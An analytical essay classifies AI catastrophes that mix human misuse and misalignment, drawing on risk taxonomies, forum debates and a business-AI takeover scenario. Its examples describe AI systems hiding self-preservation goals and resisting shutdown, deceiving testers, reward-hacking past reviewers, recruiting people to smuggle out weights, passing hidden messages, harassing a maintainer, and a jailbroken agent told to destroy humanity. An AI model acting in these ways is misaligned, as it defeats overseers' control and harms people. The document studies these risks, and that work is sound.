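# Classifying AI catastrophes that involve both misuse and misalignment

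## What misuse and misalignment mean, and how one catastrophe can be both

Researchers and governments commonly sort the catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause into two categories, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when people cause harm by directing an AI system to a harmful end, as when a terrorist group has a model design a virus. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues ends that its developers and operators did not intend, as when a system that passed every safety test later works to stop anyone from switching it off. Some catastrophes would belong in both categories. For example, a would-be dictator might direct an AI system to seize a country, and the system might then keep the country for itself. A single catastrophe to which both human misuse or recklessness and AI misalignment contribute is called a mixed case.

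Published lists of AI risks mostly separate misuse from misalignment. The risks chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has separate parts on malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as the effects on jobs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, has three similar categories, which are misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. But the categories can overlap. OpenAI's misaligned goals category includes an assistant that follows malicious instructions on a website, which also involves misuse because someone wrote those instructions with bad intentions.

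In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) examined how the field assigns causes to AI risks. The 2026 version of their database contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, and they assigned exactly one cause to each risk they could code. The cause was AI systems for 42%, humans for 38%, and "other" for the remaining fifth. "Other" includes both risks that arise between people and AI and risks whose source the original framework left unclear. These percentages are shares of listed risks, so they don't show which risks are likely. The scheme has no separate category for mixed cases, although Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from the interaction between people and AI, which earlier frameworks rarely tried to explain.

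### Whose intention counts

Each definition refers to what somebody intended, but authors disagree about whether that somebody is the developer who trained the system, the user who gives it instructions, or the public that has to live with the result. "Operator" means whoever runs a system and directs its work, whether the developer or a customer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, defines both misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent. Misuse happens when a user intentionally has the system cause harm against that intent, and misalignment happens when the system itself knowingly does so. "Knowingly" is very broad here. The system need not be able to put its reason into words, as long as the reason lies in the system or its training rather than in some outside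 circumstance. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is a coding system that earns reward for every change that goes into use and learns to take shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to notice. By contrast, a system that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has only made a mistake.

Now suppose that the developer is the villain. The heads of an AI company train a model to help them overthrow a government, and the model does as they ask. Nobody has acted against the developer's intent, so by the letter of both definitions the coup is neither misuse nor misalignment. The definitions in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) can give the opposite answer. Misuse there is any deliberate use of AI to do harm, whatever the developer wished, and misalignment, in the paper's abstract, is a conflict with human values "irrespective of developer intentions".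 A model that topples a government people want to keep conflicts with their values, so the same coup is now both. (Elsewhere in the paper Grey and Segerie speak of harm that comes about despite good human intentions, which would take the coup out of misalignment again.)

Misuse can also be defined in relation to the operator. In the discussion under AI researcher David Krueger's post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Evan Murphy proposed that misuse is what operators might do once they have an AI that is aligned with them. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.) Under this definition, the coup is only misuse, and mixed cases are impossible because misuse requires an AI that obeys its operator.

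In real products, several parties have intentions for the model, and some outrank others. OpenAI gives its own fixed rules the most authority, followed by its adjustable rules, the instructions of "developers" (customers who build on its models), and finally those of users. A model that refuses to help a user make a biological weapon is disobeying the user in order to follow OpenAI's rules. In *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) count at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. They add that when several systems with different objectives interact, there may be no single "creator's intent".

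The most workable convention defines misalignment without reference to the public's values. An obedient AI is then one that reliably does what its operator wants, whether the operator's aims are good or bad. A tyrant's use of an obedient AI is misuse alone, however much everyone else hates the result, and so is the company's coup.

### DeepMind's four areas of risk

AI can cause harm even without a hostile user or a misaligned system, and Shah and colleagues add two other areas of risk to misuse and misalignment. They name a key driver for each of the four.

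- Misuse: the user is an adversary. A hacker, for instance, attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.
- Misalignment: the AI is the adversary. It may give confident answers that survive human checking although, in the broad sense of "know", it knows they are wrong.
- Mistakes: the real world is complex. An AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
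- Structural risks: incentives, culture and the like. The harm grows out of the dealings of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues group risks by the countermeasures they call for. A developer can counter a hostile user by restricting access, monitoring requests and guarding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To counter a misaligned model, the developer needs better oversight in training and a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe ones, and structural risks because these often call for norms and institutions that a single developer cannot supply.

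They also warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and that many concrete scenarios will be mixtures. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. In such cases they would start with the defences from both areas, and they leave defences specific to the combination to future work. This is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to assign the smuggling case to a single area.

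### Structural risk

Structural risk comes from incentives and competition, not from one actor's malice or one system's fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the case for this category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, when most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents (harm from systems that behave in unintended ways). They argued that both labels tend to focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, and that policy then focuses there too.

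Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking what would have had to be different. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse looks for a malicious individual whose motives or access could change, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents looks for an engineer who could have been more careful. They pointed out that in many situations, changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They also cite a prominent, still contested account of the First World War, in which Europe's railways ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

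AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If it lets one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other may fear losing its ability to strike back and may escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Incentives can also cause what at first looks like a simple technical accident. Commentators blamed the vision system for a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

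The crash involved a machine that did not stop, engineers who took a chance with safety, and market pressure on them to do so. The online essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, concludes that structure is primarily a perspective on any risk, and that risks with structural causes can also be misuse or accidents. "Structural" is therefore a poor alternative to the other two labels when classifying catastrophes, because it addresses the separate question of why people acted as they did.

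### Four combinations

A catastrophe is a mixed case if people sought or recklessly accepted the harm and the AI also departed from what its operators intended. The examples below adapt the nuclear scenario from Zwetsloot and Dafoe and three scenarios from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety.

| | The AI did what its operators intended | The AI departed from what its operators intended |
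|---|---|---|
| People neither sought the harm nor recklessly accepted it | No, no: AI makes missiles and submarines easier to track, and a frightened state escalates to nuclear war. | No, yes: a system passes a careful company's safety tests while hiding a goal of self-preservation, then resists shutdown after release. |
| People sought the harm or recklessly accepted it | Yes, no: an extremist group gets hold of a leaked biology model and has it design a lethal virus. | Yes, yes: a bad actor gives an AI agent ambitious goals and too little supervision, and it begins to seek power over humans, him included. |

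The subject here is the "yes, yes" cell. Its edges need some care, because neither question always has a clean answer.

One contributor to the discussion of the *Clarifications* essay lists the degrees of fault that lawyers use: intent, oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident. The table draws its line between recklessness and negligence. Close to that line is Critch and Russell's category of "willful indifference", which covers creators who foresee a substantial risk to society and don't intend the harm, but let it happen in pursuit of profit or influence. In their story, a company's automated testing shows that it can gain users by getting people to cause one another problems that only the company's tools solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off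 changes. Authors disagree about whether misuse requires a wish to harm. If it does, these managers are not guilty of misuse, and many mixed cases no longer count as mixed.

The question about the AI can also be answered wrongly because a system described as "rogue" may be obeying its operators. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project bypassed its safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent, ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets, but lacked the ability to do much more. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a foretaste of rogue AI that people create on purpose. But ChaosGPT was following its operators' instructions, so a more capable version would belong in the same category as the extremists' virus. It would become a mixed case if it dropped its operators' aims and took up others.

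### Three families of mixed case

In reckless deployment, people release or use a system that they know has a serious chance of being misaligned, though they do not want it to cause harm. For example, a company might ship an agent to keep a customer even though its own testers have caught the agent deceiving them.

In a race driven by fear, a company or state cuts safety work because it worries about what a rival would do with AI, and the system it rushes out turns out to be misaligned. Bob Work, an American defence policymaker quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, knew the accident risks of autonomous weapons well. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from machine speed.

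The case of the would-be ruler who loses control begins with a human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to hold decisive power. It ends in an AI takeover, in which the AI systems hold decisive power against human wishes, including the would-be ruler's.

A single catastrophe can involve more than one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a race that leads a company to save money on information security. One of its systems then leaks, which makes it easier for someone with malicious intent to obtain. If the system is also misaligned, whoever obtains it may be in the same position as the would-be ruler.

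### What depends on the label

Estimates of risk depend most directly on how these terms are defined. If experts are asked for the chance of a misuse catastrophe and then for the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, they may include the case of the dictator who loses control of his AI in both answers or in only one, depending on how they understand the words. Adding the answers may then count that case twice. Whittlestone and her co-author make a related point about structural risk. They say loose usage is harmless in a general discussion, but anyone estimating what proportion of existential risk is structural, or deciding how much effort it deserves, has to specify which concept they mean.

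The labels can also affect funding and regulation. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements, and risks from AI systems with technical standards. Calling the dictator's case misuse suggests keeping powerful models out of his hands, while calling it misalignment suggests research on making models do what their operators want. That research alone might leave him with an AI that obeys him.

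The choice of terms also affects who gets blamed, which is what provoked Krueger. He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change, and expects reckless and negligent deployment. He objected that calling the result an "accident" excuses people who should have known better, even if they meant well. Rohin Shah, lead author of DeepMind's paper, replied in the discussion under Krueger's post that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would make it seem that developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Murphy suggested "recklessness" as a replacement. Rob Bensinger, another participant, doubted that this would help, since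 researchers who don't feel reckless at work will conclude that the warning is meant for somebody else.

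## Choosing a rule for labelling a mixed case

Giving a mixed case a single label requires an assignment rule, meaning a stated rule for choosing the label. Papers and online discussions have put forward four, which can give different labels to the same case. Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) describes a case that is hard to label under any of them.

Bob is thinking of buying an AI system that plans business strategy on its own. His business will thrive with the system and struggle without it, which makes a great difference to his life. Many other companies are buying similar systems. The systems make money for their owners, but in the long run they also gather resources and influence, and their only ultimate goal is for certain businesses to succeed on paper. Bob suspects that if this continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he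 would probably buy one without hesitating, much as companies run petrol vehicles even when their managers expect climate change to be a catastrophe centuries from now. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on thriving twenty-first-century businesses, and the future is worthless.

Grace tried three common labels on this story. By her definitions, an outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if an error caused it against the wishes of those in power. The outcome satisfies the AI systems' values, which suggests misalignment. But it also sounds like misuse, since it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, and Bob preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. The systems' makers, or legislators, may also have left the decision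 to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, since he got a great business and it got the future, at everyone else's expense. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than a weird corner case.

### What the people who ran the system wanted

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule in the discussion under Krueger's post. Suppose an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) kills every human. Under his rule, the case is misuse if the people who turned it on wanted that to happen, and an accident if they did not. He needs the distinction because newcomers tend to assume that talk of extinction from AI must be about somebody who wants it, and some still assume so after he has corrected them 25 times. His "accident" covers every bad outcome that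 follows from an AI doing things its designers never wanted, however reckless they were, so it includes misalignment.

Bob turned his system on because he wanted a thriving business, and he did not want AI to control everything. By Byrnes's rule, the catastrophe is an accident, specifically a case of misalignment. But this classification depends on what "want" means. Byrnes also describes an accident as something not "specifically intended & desired" by the people who pressed "run", which fits Bob's case well. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and Bob knew about this one. Grace's definition of misuse also depends on what people wanted, yet she finds that the case sounds like misuse, because Bob preferred this future to the alternative.

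The rule also assumes that some identifiable group started the catastrophe. Krueger objected that talking about people pressing "run" assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which rules out many possible risks. In Bob's economy, many owners each start a system, but none of them starts the takeover.

Byrnes described a case that his rule leaves without a label. Two countries are at war, and the generals on each side tell their AGI to help them win, even at the cost of killing the enemy and innocent bystanders. Together, the two systems kill everyone. Neither system did anything its designers never wanted, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a misuser. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended this result, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes granted that his line was "pretty solid" and not "rock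 solid", but he considers the unclear cases marginal, because an AI that seeks power and kills everyone is clearly doing something unintended. Bob's case is closer to the generals' than to that of the power-seeking AI, because he asks for profit and never specifies what should happen to everything else.

### Who got their way

In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger starts from a similar distinction between AGI that does something very bad as its developers intended and AGI that does so against their intentions. He finds the distinction clearer when the outcomes include more than extinction, because hardly anyone wants everybody dead, but some people may want a global dictatorship. He considers such a dictatorship a small but real risk in a world that has solved alignment.

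His rule for mixed cases is that if someone tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI, the result counts as an accident, because a person's plans for an AI do not matter if that person is completely unable to carry them out. Events would then unfold much as in any other accident. An outsider can apply this rule without knowing anyone's motives if it is clear who ended up with what.

Unlike a failed dictator, Bob got the thriving business he wanted, and the AI systems achieved their goals too. Bensinger's reason for ignoring the human's aims therefore does not apply, and his rule does not classify the case without an addition. One possible addition is to classify cases by who holds power in the end. That makes Bob's case misalignment, but only if the rule also specifies a date. Fifty years after the purchase, Bob may be rich in a world that people still run, and control may take several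 centuries to pass to the AI systems.

### Which fix would have prevented it

One reader who replied to Grace thought the old categories were still worth keeping. This reader argued that Bob's story would end well if people solved either the problem normally called misalignment or the one normally called misuse, so work on those two problems would also take care of cases that fit neither category neatly. This suggests labelling each catastrophe by the fix that would have prevented it, and giving it both labels when either fix would have been enough, as in Bob's case.

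Another reader doubted that solving misalignment would help. Suppose researchers solve intent alignment, so that they can build AI that tries to do what its operator wants. Bob can still buy a business AI, and he has more reason to, because it will really be trying to help his business succeed. A third reader replied that such an AI would eventually hand control of all its resources to Bob, and that this would not make the future worthless even if everyone bought one.

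These readers disagree partly because "solving alignment" can mean several things. Krueger lists three: an AI may be aligned with objectively correct values, consistently pursue the interests of some stakeholder, or do a particular task as intended. An AI with objectively correct values would not sacrifice the future to Bob's business. An AI that consistently pursued Bob's interests would leave him and the other buyers, or their heirs, owning everything. That might prevent the catastrophe or only turn it into a human takeover (an example of conversion). An AI that only did its task as intended could make the business thrive while people lost the future as Grace describes.

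There is also the matter of what the aligned systems go on to build. Krueger denies that alignment solves the problem of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little as AI takes over their roles. Even a system that does try to do what its owner wants, he points out, may offer to build a successor that it thinks has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Bob has already accepted worse prospects for the sake of his business and might well agree. If every generation of systems carried the same risk, independently of the others, the chance that all of the first seven successors were aligned would be 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 48%. (The 90% is Krueger's illustration and the rest of the example is invented.)

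"Solving misuse" is also ambiguous. Another of Grace's readers pointed out that Bob cannot choose between the two futures. If he refuses to buy, his business fails and AI takes over anyway, because other people will use it. He might gladly sign a contract forbidding such systems if he knew everyone else would sign. Stopping all the buyers would therefore prevent the catastrophe, but stopping only Bob would not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this kind of situation in mind when they wrote that changing any one agent may leave a risk about the same. Anyone who uses the rule has to specify the fix, including how many people it would bind.

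### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell sort societal harms from AI by asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they acted deliberately. They adapt their method, which has five questions, from the fault trees used in safety engineering. To build a fault tree, engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes with a series of questions, so that every case falls into a category.

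1. Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the type is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the type is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the type is "willful indifference".
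5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, the type is "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

If competing companies sell the systems that Bob and his rivals buy, his case stops at the first question and is labelled diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell's main story for that type closely resembles his. Competing firms sell "management assistant" software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs. Companies that keep people in charge can't match the prices of automated rivals, so almost every company automates or closes. The automated companies end up trading mostly with one another, in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside it. By the time people are sure that the web's objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on it for their basic needs and can't switch it off.

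If a single company made all the systems, the label would depend on what that company expected. The case would fall under "worse than expected" if the company foresaw a large impact but no serious danger, and under "willful indifference" if it saw the danger and sold the product anyway. Bob's knowledge makes no difference, because all the questions are about creators and he is a buyer. None of the questions is about alignment either, so a would-be dictator who builds an AI to attack people counts as weaponization even if the AI escapes his control, although Bensinger would call the same events an accident.

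The tree covers every case, but Critch and Russell warn that this alone does not make a classification useful. Their example is sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which also covers every case but isn't useful.

| Rule | Question | Verdict on Bob's case | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wanted (Byrnes) | Did the people who turned the AI on want this outcome? | Accident, and more exactly misalignment | Treating a known side effect as wanted makes it misuse. |
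| Who got their way (Bensinger) | Did people achieve what they wanted to do with the AI? | None, because Bob and the AI both got their way | Asking who holds power after several centuries makes it misalignment. |
| Which fix would have worked (Grace's readers) | Would solving misuse or solving misalignment have prevented it? | Both labels | If "aligned" only means doing the task as intended, it is misuse alone. |
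| Who is accountable (Critch and Russell) | Who created the technology, and what did they expect and intend? | Diffusion of responsibility | A single maker who foresaw the danger makes it willful indifference. |

### The case against choosing a label

Krueger would rather not force a choice between the two labels. He objects that calling a catastrophe an "accident" excuses people who should have known better, and that "misuse" misleads in the opposite direction by suggesting a villain who set out to do harm and got exactly what he intended. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. That is a fair description of Bob. Krueger later clarified that he objects less to the two words than to treating them as the only possibilities.

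Like Shah, John Wentworth defended the word "accident", saying that he associates it with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. But Olivier Coutu reported that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that no one was at fault.

Seb Farquhar took Krueger's more substantial point to be that a large part of existential risk, perhaps most of it, comes from events that are negligent but not intended, which fall between accident and misuse. If so, a forecaster who offers only those two labels has no good place for what may be the largest group of cases. Byrnes defended the word "accident" throughout but agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk from AGI.

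A participant called zeshen defended the categories by analogy with guns. Better safety procedures can prevent an actor from firing a real gun that he mistook for a prop, better laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better international relations can prevent the use of guns in war. Krueger conceded that the distinction might be useful in some very limited contexts, but thought AI was very unlike guns. The analogy shows why someone might keep the labels for choosing countermeasures, but it is less helpful for a case like Bob's, in which the AI has its own aims.

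In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He expects that as AI systems turn from tools into agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own. He thinks events from then on will look much the same as if the AI had decided to act unprompted, so he doubts that threats are best divided by whether a human or the AI took the first step.

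Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring users for misuse requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring AI systems for misalignment. Researchers who look for deceptive alignment and those who look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model, both want to know whether some input would make a seemingly well-behaved model act completely differently. Ngo also compares AI systems that pass each other hidden messages to people who jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its restrictions), since in both cases an input causes a model to do something bad.

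Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more for governance than the difference between misuse and misalignment. People usually discuss biological weapons as a risk from terrorists using openly released models, which is a reason not to release those models. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases models openly. Someone who worries mainly about states might favour open release because it helps defenders. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that runs throughout a major military.

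Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He says that most technical and governance work does not require knowing whether the humans or the AIs lead the coalition. This works for the case of the would-be dictator, since the police or the army would have to stop his coalition whoever led it. The leader's identity could still matter to them, because an AI may not fear prison as a human might. But the proposal does not cover Bob's case. He buys a legal product to improve his business, and the systems gain their power through ordinary commerce, so the case need not involve anyone grabbing power illegitimately.

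### Describing a case along several dimensions

A classifier can also avoid the choice by recording several facts about each case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of catastrophe along seven dimensions. Gradual loss of control, in which AI becomes so embedded in society that the whole system grows fragile, is the kind most like Bob's case. The table lists its codes from Chin's summary beside the codes that seem to fit Bob's case.

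| Dimension | What it records | Gradual loss of control, in Chin's summary | Bob's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is intentional | Unintentional | Disputed, since he foresaw the harm without aiming at it |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both | Variable | Both |
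| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting | Multi-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes follow in a simple chain or feed back on one another | Non-linear | Non-linear, since each purchase puts pressure on rivals to buy |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or falls on outsiders | Internalized | Externalized, since it falls mostly on later generations |
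| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one | First-order | Second-order, since the takeover follows from the systems' commercial success |

This describes Bob's case much more fully than either label does. It also shows that his case resembles Chin's environmental risk in one way, because the harm falls on people who took no part in the transaction, as Grace's comparison with petrol vehicles suggests. Chin attaches countermeasures to most of the codes, including customer identity checks and stronger security for intentional harm, maps of the interactions for harm from interacting agents, and impact assessments for harm to outsiders. A reader can therefore list measures for Bob's case without first deciding whether it is misuse.

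In their AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues record which entity caused a risk, whether the result was intentional, and whether it came before or after the AI's deployment. They had enough information to code 1,480 risks this way. Bob's catastrophe would be coded as coming after deployment, and its entity as "other" because it arises between people and AI.

A second scheme in the same database sorts risks by the kind of harm, and a risk may belong to more than one category. Bob's case could go under AI that pursues its own goals, loss of human agency, competitive dynamics, and multi-agent risks. Multi-agent risks appear in only 7% of the frameworks in the database, so published lists probably contain few cases like Bob's.

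### Signs of a bad rule

A rule is unreliable if a small change of wording reverses its classifications, as happens with Bob's intent. Slattery and colleagues define a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Bob expected the takeover, so it was intentional by their definition but not by Byrnes's. A forecaster who combined data coded under the two definitions would be counting different things under the same name.

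To check for this, Byrnes asked Krueger to imagine a browser extension that replaced "accident" everywhere with Byrnes's definition, and to say whether the texts Krueger disliked would still be objectionable. Krueger expected the replacement to cause a lot of confusion, because people who say "accident" often then argue as if nobody could have foreseen the result. Anyone writing an assignment rule can test it the same way. If an argument no longer works when the definition replaces the label, it depended on associations that the definition doesn't include.

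Another check is to have several people label the same cases separately. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users can reliably classify new risks with their scheme, and they did not have two people code every risk. Chin worked alone, and some of the codes are inconsistent. Chin codes gradual loss of control as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary, but as "variable" on both dimensions in the detailed discussion.

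A large residual category is also a bad sign. In the repository, about 310 of the coded risks have "other" as their entity. Since 35% are intentional and another 35% unintentional, roughly 30% have "other" as their intent. Coders do need somewhere to put unclear cases. But the entity code "other" also covers risks of unclear origin, so the total does not show how many mixed cases there are. Chin's summary has a similar weakness. It gives the entity as "variable" for four of the six catastrophes, though someone choosing between misuse and misalignment most needs to know the entity.

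### Matching the rule to the purpose

Forecasters need a rule that puts every catastrophe in exactly one category, using facts that an outsider could check. The most suitable is a version of Bensinger's rule, which should classify a catastrophe by who holds decisive power on a stated date rather than by whose wishes came true. If that date is several centuries away, Bob's case and the failed dictator's both count as AI takeovers, and nobody has to work out what Bob was thinking. Catastrophes in which nobody takes power, such as an engineered pandemic, need a separate category. The resulting number doesn't show how often people's recklessness or malice contributed, so a forecaster can separately estimate how many of the AI takeovers also involved either one.

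For budgeting, the most useful rule is to label a case by which fix would have prevented it, provided that a case can have two labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder imagines 100 equally likely catastrophes. Only alignment research would prevent 30 of them, only controls on misuse would prevent 20, and either would prevent the remaining 50. Controls on misuse would therefore prevent 70 if they were the only programme, but just 20 more if alignment research had already succeeded. Counting all 50 mixed cases as misalignment gives totals of 80 and 20, which could mislead the funder into spending four times as much on alignment. The funder needs all three original numbers, and single labels give only two totals. The example assumes that both programmes work perfectly and that no prevented case turns into one of the other kind.

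Ngo's technical comparisons are also relevant here. If the same monitoring system can catch both a hostile user and a misaligned model, the funder should count its benefits under both misuse and misalignment but pay for it only once.

Assigning liability requires a rule about accountability, but Critch and Russell's questions would have to cover buyers and regulators as well as creators. Their questions about what people expected and intended could also draw finer distinctions, such as the legal degrees of fault, which Krueger calls a good way to categorise cases. If Bob only suspects that AI will take over, he is reckless. If he is sure it will, he has oblique intent, because the takeover is a known side effect of what he wants. The makers may be merely negligent if they should have seen the danger but did not. None of these judgements requires deciding whether the AI was misaligned.

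Krueger applied similar reasoning to the Uber crash, in which engineers had switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake. He objected to calling this simply an accident, because he found it hard to believe they didn't realise the car would be less safe. He suggested that they may have told themselves it would make little difference, or that they had no choice because their livelihoods were at risk. Bob could offer both excuses, and in his case the first would be true. If a court asked whether the takeover would have happened without his purchase, the answer would be yes, as it would be for every other buyer. That is a reason to regulate the sale of such systems instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. Critch and Russell reach a similar conclusion about diffuse responsibility. They want regulators to oversee algorithms much as they oversee food and drugs, and they want institutions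 that can monitor how automated companies affect the world as a whole.

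## Reckless deployment of poorly aligned systems

Bob could only guess where his purchase would lead, but the companies that build, test and release AI systems know far more about them. Some may release a system despite evidence that it is misaligned. Whether a resulting catastrophe is a mixed case depends on what the deployer (whoever releases the system or puts it to work) knew and wanted.

### Four degrees of fault

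- Malice: the deployer wants the harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies who turned AI models on their targets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the case as misuse.
- Recklessness: the deployer does not want the harm but knows there is a serious chance of it and goes ahead. California accuses OpenAI of this in a lawsuit. As Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state says that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight.
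- Negligence: the deployer does not know of the danger but should. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recalls an autonomous agent that offered code to matplotlib, a software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. An owner who had never considered what an unsupervised agent might do would be negligent.
- Honest error: the deployer takes reasonable care and is wrong. Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5 before release, but according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the audit gave no warning of how severe the model's misalignment was.

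The same conduct can move from one degree to another as facts come out. If the agent's owner had already seen it attack people and left it running, he was reckless. With a company, it may be unclear whose knowledge counts, because testers may have seen signs of deception that never reached the executives who approved the release. The probability and severity of the known risk also matter. Few people would call it reckless to accept a 1% chance that a program will crash, but many would call it reckless to accept a 1% chance of killing everyone.

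Some classifications group reckless deployment with honest error. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), for example, draws a basic distinction between misuse, where humans intend to cause harm, and accidents, where they do not. Reckless deployment counts as an accident under this distinction.

### How better alignment can encourage a reckless release

A developer that does not want a catastrophe may still think deploying a poorly aligned system is worth the risk, because it would suffer only part of the harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls one consequence the "dangerous valley" problem. Alignment work can make a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, even though releasing it would still be bad for society.

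Suppose that releasing a system is worth 10 units to its developer and 30 to everyone else. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 50 units and the world as a whole, including the developer, would lose 1,000. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10/50, or 20%, but the world gains only if it is below 40/1,000, or 4%. At 30%, the developer doesn't release the system. If alignment work lowers the chance to 10%, the developer releases it, with an average gain of 5 for itself and an average loss of 60 for the world. If further work lowered the chance below 4%, both would gain on average from the release.

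A developer that knows it is in the valley and releases the system anyway is reckless. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block a release that carries more risk than society would accept. (Competition can make the gamble more tempting still.)

### How ARCHES sorts the deployment of misaligned systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort deployments of "prepotent" AI by what the developers recognised and permitted. AI is prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop it. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

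Their decision tree has five outcomes. The last column of the table adds the degrees of fault that seem to fit each one.

| Kind of deployment | When it applies | Example in ARCHES | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated | No single team is mainly responsible for the system | One group's system learns a missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published | Any degree, spread over several groups |
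| Unrecognised prepotence | The team does not realise how powerful the system is or will become | The team never assesses its power, or assesses it wrongly | Negligence if it never checked, perhaps honest error if it did |
| Unrecognised misalignment | The team does not realise that the system is or will become misaligned | The system deceives its developers about its alignment | Honest error or negligence |
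| Involuntary | The team recognises the danger, but deployment happens without its permission | Hackers obtain the system and deploy it | Negligence by the team, and anything from malice to ignorance by the hackers |
| Voluntary | The team recognises the danger and permits deployment | A military or terrorist organisation hopes to control the system and threaten its adversaries | Malice, recklessness or both |

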